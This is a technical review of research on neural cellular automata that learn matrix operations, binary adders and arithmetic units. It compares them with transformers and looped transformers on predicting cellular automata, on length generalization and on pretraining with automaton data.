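The learned matrix W turns the hardware into one score per network. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and a lower T gives the highest score more weight. With two networks and scores of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12 if T is 1, but 0.98 and 0.02 if T is 0.5. Béna and colleagues call this an attention mechanism, but it only weights the proposals within one cell and, unlike a transformer's global attention, carries no information across the grid.

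In the first version, every cell had its own hardware, learned separately for each task. This worked, but hardware that moved a matrix from the bottom left to the top right could not move it back, and a larger matrix needed new hardware. The second version has only three learned parts: a marker for input cells, a marker for output cells, and a label, placed in every cell, that identifies the operation. A person assembles these parts for each problem, so matrices can vary in size and position.

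Training mixed all the operations. Errors on any operation adjusted the shared rule, but only multiplication errors adjusted the multiplication label. The loss compared the output region with the target at a random step in the last quarter of the run, which encouraged answers that last for a while. To add a new operation later, one can freeze the rule and train only new hardware. This was about twice as fast as retraining everything, though Béna and colleagues say a fuller comparison is still needed.

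### A digit classifier in 8 × 8 pieces

Béna and colleagues report that a single rule learned all the operations, but they give no error rates for them. Their only accuracy figures come from a test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. A simple classifier multiplies the pixels by a 784 × 10 matrix of weights to get a score for each of the ten digits, then picks the digit with the highest score.

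That matrix is too large for an automaton trained on 8 × 8 products, so the team split the calculation into 8 × 8 blocks. Since 784 is 98 × 8, each score is the sum of 98 partial results. The automaton computed the block products in parallel, without further training. The team then read the results off the grid, added them outside the automaton and picked the highest score.

The original classifier was right on 84% of the images and the automaton's version on about 60%. (A figure in Béna's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Physical Constraints and Functional Demands Shape Modular Neuromorphic Intelligence*, gives 86% for the original.) The two versions chose the same digit about 69% of the time. Both can have been right on at most about 60% of the images, so they must have made the same mistake on at least about 9%. The automaton was therefore reproducing some of the original's behaviour, including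 some of its errors.

The team attributes the lost accuracy to errors that accumulate over many small products. If each partial result has an independent random error of typical size e, the error in a sum of 98 is about 10e, because it grows with the square root of the number of terms. If the errors all have the same sign, it can reach 98e. A block product that looks accurate by itself may therefore not be accurate enough to use in the full sum.

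### How far this is from universality

The hardware can also change between operations. In one demonstration, the automaton copied a matrix into two corners of the grid, multiplied the copies and placed the product in a third corner, then rotated the product and moved it back to the starting position. Before each operation, the team replaced the hardware so that the previous outputs became inputs. Any error in one result passed into the next operation, and each result had to stay stable until the automaton used it.

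A universal automaton would have to choose each operation based on earlier results and keep going for as long as the program runs. Here the sequence of operations came from outside the grid. Béna and colleagues present the work as a first step, and the thesis repeats the results a year later without a proof of universality.

Neural cellular automata can be universal, since Gilpin's construction turns Rule 110 into a convolutional network. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that its model, SEAD, is universal because it learned Rule 110 from examples. Both results rely on a rule that Cook had already proved universal. Béna and colleagues instead want training to find a universal machine by itself, in a system with continuous states where small disturbances can grow.

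### Bits as discs

In *NCPU*, Zhechev and Walas (2026) asked whether a trained local rule can do exact digital logic, without addressing universality. They trained a separate model for each task, using the standard growing automaton. Each cell perceives a 5 × 5 area for single gates and a 7 × 7 area for adders.

A disc of cells with a radius of 4 represents each bit. Every cell in the disc is +1 for a 1 and −1 for a 0, while empty cells are 0. To read a bit, Zhechev and Walas take the sign of the disc's average, so a few wrong cells do no harm. Inputs are on the left of the grid and outputs on the right. For a 4-bit adder, the better of two layouts looks like this, with the lowest bits at the bottom:

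```
inputs                  outputs
                        carry-out
A3  B3                  S3
A2  B2                  S2
A1  B1                  S1
A0  B0                  S0
```

The input starts in two channels. The rule can overwrite one of them, and the answer appears there. The other is read-only, so the input remains visible throughout the run.

The loss is a masked squared error:

loss = average of (value − target)² over the cells in the output discs

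The mask excludes all other cells, so training gives them no target and the rule can use them to carry signals. For gates and adders, the average covers every step of the rollout, which rewards early answers, but the loss also penalises guessing. If the target is +1, a cell's loss is 0 at +1, 1 at 0 and 4 at −1. When both answers are equally likely, guessing gives an average loss of 2, while staying at 0 gives a loss of 1. The loss therefore favours leaving a disc neutral until the necessary information arrives.

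Zhechev and Walas had to drop the standard rule's test that resets dead cells to 0. With the test in place, almost no run learned even a single gate, because signals have to cross cells whose values are close to 0.

### Gates and adders

The table shows how much training each task needed before a model first got every bit right on a batch of random inputs. Each figure is an average over ten runs with different random seeds.

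| Task | Training steps |
|---|---|
| AND, OR, NAND, NOR | 35–54 |
| XNOR, XOR | 67 and 85 |
| Majority of three bits | 116 |
| Half-adder | 366 |
| 4-bit adder, two columns | 3,770 |
| 4-bit adder, one column | 9,976 |
| 8-bit adder, two columns | 5,142 |
| 8-bit adder, one column | not reached in 20,000 |

A half-adder adds two bits and outputs their sum and a carry. Longer numbers are harder to add because each position also needs the carry from the next lower position. All ten runs succeeded on every task except the last.

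In the one-column layout, both numbers share a single column. On eight bits, none of the ten runs succeeded, and the best results were between 6.4 and 7 correct bits out of nine. Continuing one run to 50,000 training steps did not help. Zhechev and Walas suggest that the two-column layout works better because it places matching bits side by side. The one-column layout also needed a larger grid for eight bits, 80 × 192 cells instead of 80 × 112, so longer distances in general may have contributed. On four bits, where both layouts used the same grid, the two-column layout still trained 2.6 times as fast.

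Random test inputs could miss rare errors, so Zhechev and Walas retrained some of the adders and tested them on every possible pair of numbers:

| Adder | Models | Pairs tested per model | Wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 13 | 256 | none in 11 models, one each in two |
| 8-bit, two columns | 2 | 65,536 | 7 and 6 |

These figures are for step 128, the end of the longest training rollout. Requiring the answer to be correct at every step from 64 to 128 added three failures, all on eight bits. An error rate of one in 10,000 is very low for a neural network but far too high for an adder in a processor, which performs billions of additions.

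### The carry moves as a wave

Adding 1 to 127 is a demanding case because the carry has to pass through seven positions:

```
  01111111
+ 00000001
  10000000
```

In the trained 8-bit adder, a wave starts near the lowest output bit and moves up the column over about 30 steps. The higher output discs stay close to neutral until the wave reaches them. The adder works in the same order as a standard ripple-carry circuit, although the training data did not show the intermediate steps.

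Zhechev and Walas measured when each output bit became correct and stayed correct. Bits that needed no carry settled after six to nine steps, and bits at the end of an eight-bit chain of carries settled after 33 to 35. Each bit in the chain added about 3.5 steps on average across the three models they measured, with a range from 2.6 to 4.4.

To find out whether the adders rely on this wave, they held one hidden channel at 0 throughout the run. Most channels turned out to be necessary for every addition, but each model had one that mattered mainly for carries:

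| Model | Correct without a carry | Correct with a carry chain of three or more bits |
|---|---|---|
| First 8-bit adder | 90% | 18% |
| Second 8-bit adder | 90% | 0% |
| 4-bit adder | 88% | 0% |

Only ten of the 8-bit test inputs had no carry, so each 90% in the table means nine out of ten. The contrast is still large enough to show that the channel has a special role in carrying.

### From three bits to eight

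If an adder has learned to pass a carry locally from one position to the next, it should also work on numbers longer than those it was trained on. Zhechev and Walas trained models on numbers of at most two, three, four, five or six bits and tested them on numbers of up to eight. The grid size and the position of the lowest bit stayed the same, so the extra bits filled discs in a part of the grid that had been empty during training.

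Models trained on numbers of at least three bits got at least 98% of the output bits right at every length up to eight bits. Those trained on two-bit numbers did steadily worse as the numbers got longer. Zhechev and Walas suggest, without having tested it, that three bits are enough because a three-bit number has a middle position, where a carry can come in from below and go out above.

The share of correct sums may be lower than 98%, since one wrong bit makes the whole sum wrong. An 8-bit addition has nine output bits, so if 2% of all bits are wrong, up to 18% of the sums could be wrong.

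Much longer numbers would also take more time. At 3.5 steps per bit, a carry would need about 350 steps to pass through 100 bits, nearly three times the longest training rollout.

### Answers that fade

The adders do not hold their answers for that long. Zhechev and Walas ran four of them for 1,024 steps. By step 256, three were right on only 2% to 69% of the pairs. The fourth still held half of its answers at step 1,024. The correct sum is therefore not a fixed point, so it has to be read at the right time.

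The adders' rollouts began with only the input on the grid, and the loss covered at most 128 steps, so training never penalised changes after that. A pool of earlier states prevented the same problem in the growing automata that Zuo and colleagues tested. It might help here too, if each stored state kept its own input and correct sum. The rule could use the read-only copy of the input to restore a damaged answer.

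The state could keep oscillating slightly, like the geckos that Kvalsund and Stovold studied, and a disc would still give the right bit as long as its average stayed on the correct side of 0. Zhechev and Walas name stable outputs as one of their next steps.

### An arithmetic unit that did not converge

A processor's arithmetic logic unit (ALU) performs whichever operation a control code selects. Zhechev and Walas tried to train one rule for eight operations on 8-bit numbers: addition, subtraction, AND, OR, XOR, NOT, and rotation of the bits left or right. An extra column of discs held the control code. The outputs were the eight bits of the result, a carry-out bit, and a "branch" bit, which shows whether the result meets a chosen condition, such as being zero.

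They could afford only one run, which had not converged after 600,000 training steps. The bits of the result were 99.7% correct on average, and the branch bit was correct 86.3% of the time. The carry-out bit had mixed results:

| Operation | Carry-out correct |
|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, left rotation | 37–45% |
| Right rotation | 100% |
| AND, OR, XOR, NOT | 100%, but the correct value is always 0 |

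With 64 tests per operation, 37% to 45% is consistent with guessing, which would give 50%, so the rule had not learned the carry-out for three operations. Zhechev and Walas suggest that the carry wave is harder to sustain when the same grid also has to handle other operations. But at least 98.6% of the result bits were correct for every operation, and addition can reach that accuracy only if carries usually travel between positions. The failure may therefore lie in delivering the final carry to its own disc. Their explanation also does not cover left rotation, which only copies one input bit to the carry-out. They say they cannot explain why left rotation failed when right rotation succeeded.

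### Designed and learned automata

A designer can prove that a ripple-carry adder is correct without testing every sum. Every position uses the same circuit, which receives two bits and a carry, so checking its eight possible inputs is enough for numbers of any length. Nobody has isolated a component like this in a trained adder. Testing every pair of inputs was practical for 8-bit numbers, but there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of 32-bit numbers.

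Designed automata also store information more reliably. A glider in one of Rendell's memory loops in Life has exactly the same shape after a million steps. The trained adders never round their values to −1 or +1 during the run, so small changes can build up. The logic circuits that Miotti and colleagues trained avoid this because their cells hold only 0s and 1s. A rule can still overwrite a correct bit with a wrong one, so discrete states don't guarantee that an answer will last.

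The learned adders are more robust in another respect, because they work even though a random half of the cells skip each update. Skipping updates this way would break up a glider in Life within a few steps.

The greatest difference is in how much a person has to arrange by hand. In Life, the builder has to place every gun and reflector. Zhechev and Walas chose only the positions of the discs, and training found a way to route the signals between them. But each adder's rule can only add, whereas Loizeau's computer in Life can run many programs. Béna and colleagues' system falls between these two, with one rule for several operations and hardware that a person lays out for each problem. The *NCPU* project page lists similar planned additions, including read-only layers that mark the inputs and outputs and a selector for different gates.

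A learned rule can also write the hardware. Guichard and Nichele (2026), in *MetaLearnNCA*, coupled two automata to classify images. The first reads an image together with 24 channels that it can read but not change, which they call a spatial program. The second receives a map of the first one's errors on a few labelled examples and rewrites the program. The two repeat this several times while their rules stay fixed. After training on handwritten characters from many alphabets, the pair was given ten examples of each MNIST digit and classified new ones with 89.7% accuracy, compared with 79.2% for the best of four standard methods. So far the method has been used to recognise images, where the picture determines where the input goes, but not to do arithmetic.

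## Transformers that predict cellular automata

A neural cellular automaton can run for as many steps as its user chooses, but an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers. Predicting classical automata is a good way to test how much this limits the transformer.

### What a single pass can compute

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass from input to output. A transformer reads its input as tokens, which may be pieces of words or, here, cells. The proof covers transformers that have a fixed number of layers and use at most a fixed multiple of log n bits for each internal number, where n is the number of tokens. For a million tokens, log n is about 20.

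Every such transformer computes a function in the class TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with constant depth and a number of gates polynomial in the input length. A threshold gate counts the 1s among its inputs and compares the count with a fixed number. Constant depth means that the longest chain of gates does not grow with the input. One simple program must also be able to generate the circuits for all input lengths. Attention fits into this class because it takes weighted averages, and threshold circuits can add up many numbers in constant depth.

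Neary and Woods showed that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is P-complete. If one fixed transformer could do it in a single pass for every starting row and every t, TC⁰ would equal P, which few computer scientists believe.

The limit applies to one network that has to work for all t, but a deep enough transformer can handle any particular t. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, describes how a single transformer layer can apply any two-state rule of radius 1 exactly, so t layers can carry out t steps.

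A wide layer can also compute several steps at once by storing a lookup table. After five steps of Rule 110, a cell depends on 11 starting cells, so the table needs 2,048 entries. Each further step makes the table four times as large, and 50 steps would take about 2.5 × 10³⁰ entries. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows more generally that a transformer of fixed depth probably cannot solve problems outside TC⁰ unless its width grows faster than any polynomial.

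In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) use Rule 110 as an example of an "inherently serial" problem and write that it has to be simulated step by step, without shortcuts. That claim is too strong, because the five-step table is a shortcut, but no shortcut can reduce the work to a constant number of steps unless TC⁰ equals P. Liu and colleagues also point out that the theory is about the worst case, and many starting rows may be easy. Merrill and Sabharwal add that the theory applies only to large enough inputs.

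### Writing steps down, and looping

A transformer can get around the limit by using chain of thought, in which it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. With a polynomial number of written steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, according to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that T written steps are enough to simulate a circuit with T gates.

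A transformer can simulate Rule 110 by writing one cell per token. To find a single cell after 100 steps, it would write the 10,000 cells in that cell's light cone: 199 at step 1, 197 at step 2, and so on down to one at step 100. Each cell depends on only three earlier tokens, but the whole network has to run once for each.

A looped transformer instead applies the same layers repeatedly to its internal state before it answers. One loop can update a whole row, so 100 loops can replace the 10,000 written cells. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a general result that looped transformers can do whatever deterministic chain of thought can do in the same number of iterations.

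The number of loops has to grow with the task. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that the problems transformers can solve with blank tokens as extra workspace and about (log n)ᵈ loops, for some fixed d, are exactly those in NC. These transformers therefore cannot predict Rule 110 in general unless P = NC. One loop for each step of the automaton is enough. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that extra workspace does not help without extra loops because it only makes the circuit wider.

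Neither method changes how attention works, so the limit comes from the number of sequential steps, not from attention being global. A neural cellular automaton that runs for a fixed number of steps is even more limited, because it cannot compare cells that are too far apart. Attention can average all the cells in one layer, which is enough to solve density classification, a task that no single local rule can solve perfectly.

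### Four properties to keep apart

Neural cellular automata combine four properties, and a transformer can have some of them without the others.

| Property | Neural cellular automaton | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cell reads only nearby cells | yes | no | no |
| Same rule at every place | yes | same weights, plus position codes | same weights, plus position codes |
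| Same rule at every step | yes | no, each layer has its own weights | yes |
| As many steps as needed | yes | no | yes, if the number of loops can change |

Position codes tell a transformer where each token is, so it can learn to treat tokens differently depending on their position. Chain of thought lets an ordinary transformer apply the same network repeatedly, once for each token it writes, and take more steps by writing more tokens.

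A looped transformer with an adjustable number of loops differs from a neural cellular automaton only in lacking locality. Comparing the two is therefore a better test of locality than comparing the automaton with an ordinary transformer, which differs from it in several ways.

### Learning one step of Life

In 2024, Jaime Berkovich and Markus Buehler trained LifeGPT, a 12-layer transformer, to predict the next step of Life on a 32 × 32 grid with joined edges. After training on 10,000 random boards, it predicted 109 of 110 new boards perfectly, as *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) reports.

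This accuracy is good, but reaching it took a lot of data. The training boards contain about ten million cells, each an example of one of only 512 possible neighbourhoods. A transformer lacks the inductive bias of a convolutional network, so it first has to learn which tokens are neighbours and that the same rule holds at every position.

*The Geometry of Logic* also trained a transformer on only ten pairs of 6 × 6 boards, plus many shifted, rotated and reflected copies of those pairs. The transformer predicted 80.5% of new boards entirely correctly. The copies partly make up for the missing inductive bias, since the network can learn from them that Life's rule is the same everywhere and in every direction.

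### Working out an unknown rule

LifeGPT learned one rule during training. Burtsev (2024), in *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, instead tested whether a transformer could work out a rule it had not seen in training from ten successive rows of 20 cells generated by that rule. Elementary automata have radius 1, but the rules in this paper have radius 2, so there are about 4.3 billion of them.

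A neighbourhood of five cells has 32 possible patterns. Burtsev estimated that a sequence needs about 6.5 rows to contain all of them, and the transformers' accuracy stopped improving at eight rows. Given ten rows, a four-layer transformer predicted 96% of the cells in the next row correctly. A larger model, AutomataGPT, later reached 98.5% accuracy on unseen two-dimensional rules after training on 100 others.

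*Spatial Induction Heads* (Kazemian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a transformer can do this with only two layers. The first layer gathers the states of the relevant neighbours from the previous row. The second finds earlier cells that had the same neighbourhood and copies their state. For example, if the three cells above the next cell are 110, the network finds earlier cells with 110 above them. Under Rule 110 all of these are 1, so it predicts a 1.

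The trained networks predicted between 99.99% and 100% of cells correctly under unseen deterministic rules, even when they continued from their own predictions. Kazemian and colleagues tested them only on sequences that showed every neighbourhood at least once, which makes the task easier than Burtsev's. They tested rows of cells with two or three states and grids with the five-cell von Neumann neighbourhood.

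To check the explanation, they blocked attention to the neighbours in the first layer, or to the matching examples in the second. Accuracy fell in both cases, but blocking the same number of random cells had little effect. The position codes contained no information about the grid at the start of training, so the networks had learned locality from the data.

In a harder test, Gray hid part of Rule 150, under which a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells in its neighbourhood are 1. Gray removed one of the eight possible neighbourhoods from the training signal, so the network never received the correct answer for it. Similar neighbourhoods are misleading because changing any one cell reverses the result. The only clue was that a wrong answer for the hidden neighbourhood would cause errors in later rows.

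A two-layer transformer trained to predict four rows in succession recovered the rule's hidden entry in eight of 80 runs. Longer training succeeded in 47 of 60 cases that had failed at first. For a radius-2 rule with eight of its 32 entries hidden, the transformer succeeded in all ten runs without built-in locality, averaging 96.7% accuracy on the hidden cases. A convolutional network, helped by its built-in locality, reached 100%.

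### Several steps in one pass

Burtsev's transformer predicted the next row with 96% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 80% when it had to skip one row and to below 75% when it had to skip two or three. Guessing would get about half of the cells right. Finding the rule was not the only difficulty, because a network that was given the rule was nearly perfect when skipping one row but still only about 75% accurate when skipping more.

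Adding layers improved prediction. When Burtsev trained the networks on all the intermediate rows, they needed two layers to predict one step, four for two steps, seven for three and ten for four. The two-layer requirement for one step agrees with the mechanism that Kazemian and colleagues found.

A follow-up, *Beyond Memorization* (2025), counted a prediction as correct only if the whole row was right. A four-layer transformer predicted 95% of rows correctly one step ahead, 40% two steps ahead and less than 25% after that. Making the layers wider hardly helped. Adding layers improved predictions up to three steps ahead, but four steps remained too hard even with 16 layers. These results are worse than Burtsev's, perhaps because the follow-up used a stricter measure and narrower layers.

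The follow-up also tried several ways of adding sequential steps to the four-layer network:

- letting the network repeat its layers a variable number of times added about one step;
- letting it write its own intermediate tokens, with a reward only for the final answer, made three steps possible;
- training it to write out every intermediate row gave over 90% accuracy up to four steps ahead.

These results fit the theory, but the TC⁰ limit does not explain the failures. It applies to large inputs, whereas these rows had 20 cells and the networks failed after two steps. A constant-depth circuit could solve a task of this size with a large lookup table, but training did not find a solution.

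### One loop for each step

If a looped transformer can learn to compute one step of an automaton per loop, running more loops should predict more steps. Kavuncu and Hafez (2026) tested this in *LSTM-UT* with Rule 30, a chaotic elementary automaton in which a cell's new state is left XOR (centre OR right). Their looped transformers had a single layer, which ran t times to predict the state of a 64-cell ring t steps ahead. Training covered 1 to 12 steps and compared only the final row with the correct one.

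The plain version learned the 12 steps, but its accuracy dropped below 95% of rows somewhere between steps 18 and 31. The best-known alternative they tested, which let each loop read the states from all earlier loops, did even worse. A very simple change solved the problem:

new state = λ × old state + change computed by the layer

The plain version has λ = 1, so it carries the old state forward in full.

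| λ | Rows entirely correct at step 60 | Loops needed to halve a small error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 39 |
| 0.9 | 99.6% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 99.98% | 1 |

With λ = 0.9, an old error shrinks to 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of its original size after six loops unless the layer renews it. This is close to what Kavuncu and Hafez measured. The four-relu formula for Rule 110 is stable for a similar reason, since it pulls slightly wrong values back to exact ones. Six designs with some form of decay reached step 60 in all 30 runs, and in 29 of those runs more than half of the rows were still correct at step 1,000.

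A looped transformer can learn a rule that keeps working far beyond its training, even though its attention is global. Besides the loop, this required errors to die out. Neural cellular automata also need their errors to die out, and a fixed decay might be worth trying in the adders whose answers fade.

Tying each loop to one step of the automaton may also matter. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) trained several looped transformers to predict Life any requested number of steps ahead, on boards up to 17 × 17. The number of loops in these models did not depend on the number of steps. An ordinary transformer got 8.2% of boards entirely right. Two looped models, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), did no better, with 5.0% and 7.1%. A third looped model reached 55.4%, and the team's own model reached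 66.1%.

The looped transformer was almost as accurate on unfamiliar tests, which included new starting boards and up to ten more steps than in training. But the ordinary transformer's accuracy hardly fell on those tests either, so the result does not prove that the loop had learned a step it could repeat. Processing each training batch of 8,192 examples in four parts instead of all at once reduced accuracy on the unfamiliar tests from 63% to 38%.

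### Automata as reasoning tests

*Beyond Memorization* also turned its task into a word problem for large language models. Friends sit around a table, and whether each one raises a hand depends on what the friends within a given radius did in the previous round. With seven friends and radius 1, and given five rounds as examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly predicted the first round after the examples 72% of the time and the fourth 69% of the time. The small difference suggests that most of its errors came from failing to find the rule rather than from applying it repeatedly. With 20 friends and radius 2, none of the models tested reached 10% accuracy.

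*CellARC* (Lžičař, 2025) introduced a benchmark of puzzles made from one-dimensional automata with several states. Each puzzle gives five examples of a rule at work, and the model must predict the result in a sixth case. A transformer with ten million parameters, trained on 95,000 puzzles, got 58.0% of the output tokens right on puzzles similar to its training data and 32.4% on puzzles outside that range. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scored 62.3% and 48.1% on smaller samples, so its lead was larger on the unfamiliar puzzles.

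The small transformer also did better than HRM and TRM, so looping was no advantage here either. These scores are all for models from 2025, and newer language models may do much better.

### Automata as training data for language models

Training a transformer to predict cellular automata might also improve its performance on other tasks. *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024) trained language models on data from elementary automata and then tested them on other tasks. Models trained on rules from Wolfram's class 4 did best. The current row is enough to compute the next under any elementary rule, and models trained on simple rules often used only that row. The paper suggests that models trained on more complex rules also learned to use earlier rows, and that this helped them on the other tasks.

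Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, applied the idea to models with up to three billion parameters. They added a short first phase of training on automata before the usual training on text. The data came from neural cellular automata with random weights, which nobody had trained to do anything:

1. Create a small network with random weights as the rule, and fill a 12 × 12 grid at random with cells in ten possible states.
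2. Run the rule and record each grid.
3. Compress the record with gzip, a common file-compression program, and keep it only if the result is more than half the original size. This removes runs that are too predictable.
4. Cut each grid into 2 × 2 blocks and turn each of the 10,000 possible blocks into its own token.

The transformer then learned to predict the next token. Each sequence had a new rule, which the transformer had to infer from the earlier grids. A grid takes up 38 tokens, including a marker at each end. A block depends on the 4 × 4 cells around it in the previous grid, so the transformer has to learn to use information that is mostly between 31 and 45 tokens back.

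The first phase used 164 million tokens, or about 80,000 sequences of the maximum length. Lee and colleagues then kept the weights of the main network, replaced the parts specific to the vocabulary, and trained the model on ordinary text, mathematics or code. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between, so lower is better.

Perplexity was generally 4% to 6% lower than without the first phase, and 8.6% lower for the best model with 400 million parameters. The models also reached the same perplexity with 1.3 to 1.6 times fewer tokens. For the largest model, the automaton data added less than 0.2% to its 98 billion tokens of text. Gains on reasoning tests were mostly modest, such as a rise from 36.6% to 37.9% on a set of school mathematics problems when the model had 32 attempts at each.

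Models trained first on cellular automata reached 5% lower perplexity and trained 1.4 times faster than models trained first on ordinary text, even when the text phase had 1.6 billion tokens, about ten times as many as the automata phase. Lee and colleagues suggest that models at first learn mostly superficial patterns from text, whereas they have to find a hidden rule to predict each automaton.

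To find out where the benefit was stored, they reset different parts of the network after the first phase. Resetting the attention weights hurt performance the most. Keeping the weights of the other layers made no difference for code and hurt performance on web text. After the first phase, the network also had 22 times as many attention heads that detect earlier matches as a random network. This resembles the matching that Kazemian and colleagues found in the second layer of their model.

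Web text benefited most from automaton data that was hard to compress, and code benefited most from data that compressed to 30–40% of its original size. Code itself compresses to about 32%, compared with 60–70% for web text.

The automata only generated the data, and the model that learned from them was an ordinary transformer, so these experiments are not evidence that local rules compute better than global attention. At most, they suggest that local rules can generate sequences with a hidden structure with little compute, and that attention is good at learning to find that structure.

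Even that benefit is now in doubt. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and found a similar gain of 5.4%. They then made the random starting values of the token vectors much smaller, as is common in other models. This improved the model trained without automata by 9.0% and eliminated the difference between the two methods.

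Lee and colleagues argued that their gains were not an artefact of the starting weights, because automata also did better than a method that copies simple statistics of trained weights. But that control did not test a better starting scale for the token vectors. Extra computing time is unlikely to explain the gain in their largest model, since the first phase was short. A poorly initialised baseline is a more plausible explanation, although Stern and colleagues did not repeat the experiment at three billion parameters.

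In further tests, Stern and colleagues chose the best starting weights for each method. Training on automata still helped when the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not when it had a billion. When automata took part of a fixed computing budget, the model never did better than one trained on text for the whole budget, even if that meant repeating the same text several times.

Stern and colleagues also found that models began to get worse at predicting automata as soon as training on text started. Making automata 5% of every batch prevented this, but did not significantly improve the models' predictions of text.

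## Addition and multiplication at lengths never trained on

Zhechev and Walas tested their adders only on numbers of up to eight bits. Other researchers have tested both local rules and transformers on much longer numbers.

### A carry that moves one cell per step

A simple local rule can add two binary numbers written in aligned columns. Each cell holds two bits, one in a sum row and one in a carry row, and the rows start out as the two numbers. At each step, a cell's new sum bit is the XOR of its two bits. Its new carry bit is the AND of the two bits in the cell to its right. For 0111 + 0001, or 7 + 1, the rule gives:

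```
          sum     carries
step 0    0111    0001
step 1    0110    0010
step 2    0100    0100
step 3    0000    1000
step 4    1000    0000
```

The two rows add up to 8 at every step. XOR adds two bits without the carry, and AND gives the carry, which is worth twice as much and so moves one place to the left. When no carries remain, the sum row is the answer and the grid is at a fixed point. The same argument works for numbers of any length.

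Adding 1 to a row of n 1s takes n + 1 steps, but most sums finish much sooner. When two random n-bit numbers are added, each place passes a carry on with probability one half, so the longest carry usually crosses only about log₂ n places, or about 20 for million-bit numbers.

### What locality costs

A carry-lookahead adder, a standard circuit in processors, avoids the wait for long carries. It first determines whether each place generates a carry (both bits are 1) or would pass one on (exactly one bit is 1). It then merges neighbouring blocks of places, where G means that a block generates a carry and P that it passes one on:

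G = G_left OR (P_left AND G_right)

P = P_left AND P_right

Blocks double in size with each round, so about log₂ n rounds are enough to find every carry. In 0111 + 0001, the rightmost place generates a carry and the next two places pass it on. The circuit merges those two places into one block in the first round, then joins that block to the rightmost place in the second, which gives the carry into the fourth place. The local rule needs three steps to get the same carry.

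Carry-lookahead addition of two million-bit numbers takes about 20 rounds, while passing a carry one position at a time can take a million steps. But the last rounds need wires between positions hundreds of thousands apart. A local rule has no such wires, and it can move information only a fixed number of cells per step, so no comparable shortcut is possible.

Circuits with threshold gates can add in constant depth, rather than in log n rounds. A carry enters a place exactly when some place to its right generates one and every place in between passes it on. A circuit can test all these possibilities at once. Threshold gates can also multiply and compute parity (whether the number of 1s is odd) in constant depth. The TC⁰ limit on a transformer's single pass therefore does not explain why transformers struggle with these tasks.

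*Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can add numbers whose length is exponential in the size of its internal vectors, if digits with the same place value share a position code. The main obstacle is training a model to find such a solution.

### The Neural GPU

In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015), Kaiser and Sutskever trained what was in effect a neural cellular automaton, five years before the growing gecko. Their Neural GPU has a grid four cells wide and as long as the input. Each cell holds 24 numbers, and all cells apply the same 3 × 3 filters. The network runs for as many steps as the input has symbols.

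The Neural GPU was given the two numbers to add one after the other, a deliberate choice that made addition harder because the model had to bring matching digits together itself. If the numbers are aligned, correct sums form a regular language, because a finite automaton that reads from the lowest digit only has to store the carry. Multiplication isn't regular even with aligned numbers, but a suitable cellular automaton can multiply two n-bit numbers in a number of steps proportional to n.

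The training data contained only problems and answers, with numbers of up to 20 bits. The best models made no errors when tested on adding and multiplying 2,000-bit numbers. By comparison, a recurrent network with attention got 73% of 25-bit sums right and none at 100 bits.

These results came from the best of 729 training runs, and usually only a few models worked at 2,000 bits. Training also had to start with short numbers and rotate through six sets of weights before gradually forcing them to become identical. Multiplying long decimal numbers did not work at all.

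### Carries that random tests miss

Price, Zaremba and Sutskever found in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016) that models with over 99% accuracy on long random sums usually failed when a carry had to cross more than about 20 places. In random binary numbers, a carry crosses k places with probability 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for k = 20. Tests on random 2,000-bit numbers therefore mostly involve carries of about ten places.

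Even with long carries in the training data, models trained on 20-digit numbers usually learned to handle carries of length 20 but not 30.

Price and colleagues then trained a decimal adder 1,121 times from different random starts. In 94% of the models, the error rate passed 50% at carries of seven to nine digits. The best model didn't pass 50% until carries reached 112 digits. By a rough extrapolation, finding one that could handle 1,000 digits would take 200 million attempts.

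Larger models and a curriculum that moved from binary to base 4 to decimal made it possible to train the Neural GPU to multiply decimal numbers. But one model with less than 1% error on random 100-digit numbers got 38 of the 100 products of two single digits wrong when the digits had many leading zeros. For example, it could compute 2 × 2, but failed when each 2 had 99 zeros before it.

In a brief test, adding an attention mechanism that could move blocks of data across the grid did not improve the results. Aligning the two numbers by hand made addition easier to learn and multiplication harder.

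### SEAD: rounding after every step

In *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026), Zichao Wei of Saarland University argues that a network needs three properties to work on inputs of any length: locality, the same rule at every place and step, and stable states that remove small errors. The resulting model, SEAD, is a neural cellular automaton whose rule is a small convolutional network.

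The network learns to predict each cell's next symbol from random states. When it runs, each cell takes the most likely symbol after every step, which discards any numerical error too small to change the choice. The run ends at a fixed point, so the model doesn't need a preset number of steps.

Wei trained SEAD on 16-bit inputs. In the parity task, each cell has to show whether the number of 1s up to that point is odd. The addition tests included random numbers and the worst case, a row of 1s plus 1. Every answer was correct:

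| Length in bits | Rows tested for parity | Steps for a random sum | Steps for the worst-case sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,000 | 9 | 17 |
| 1,024 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,025 |
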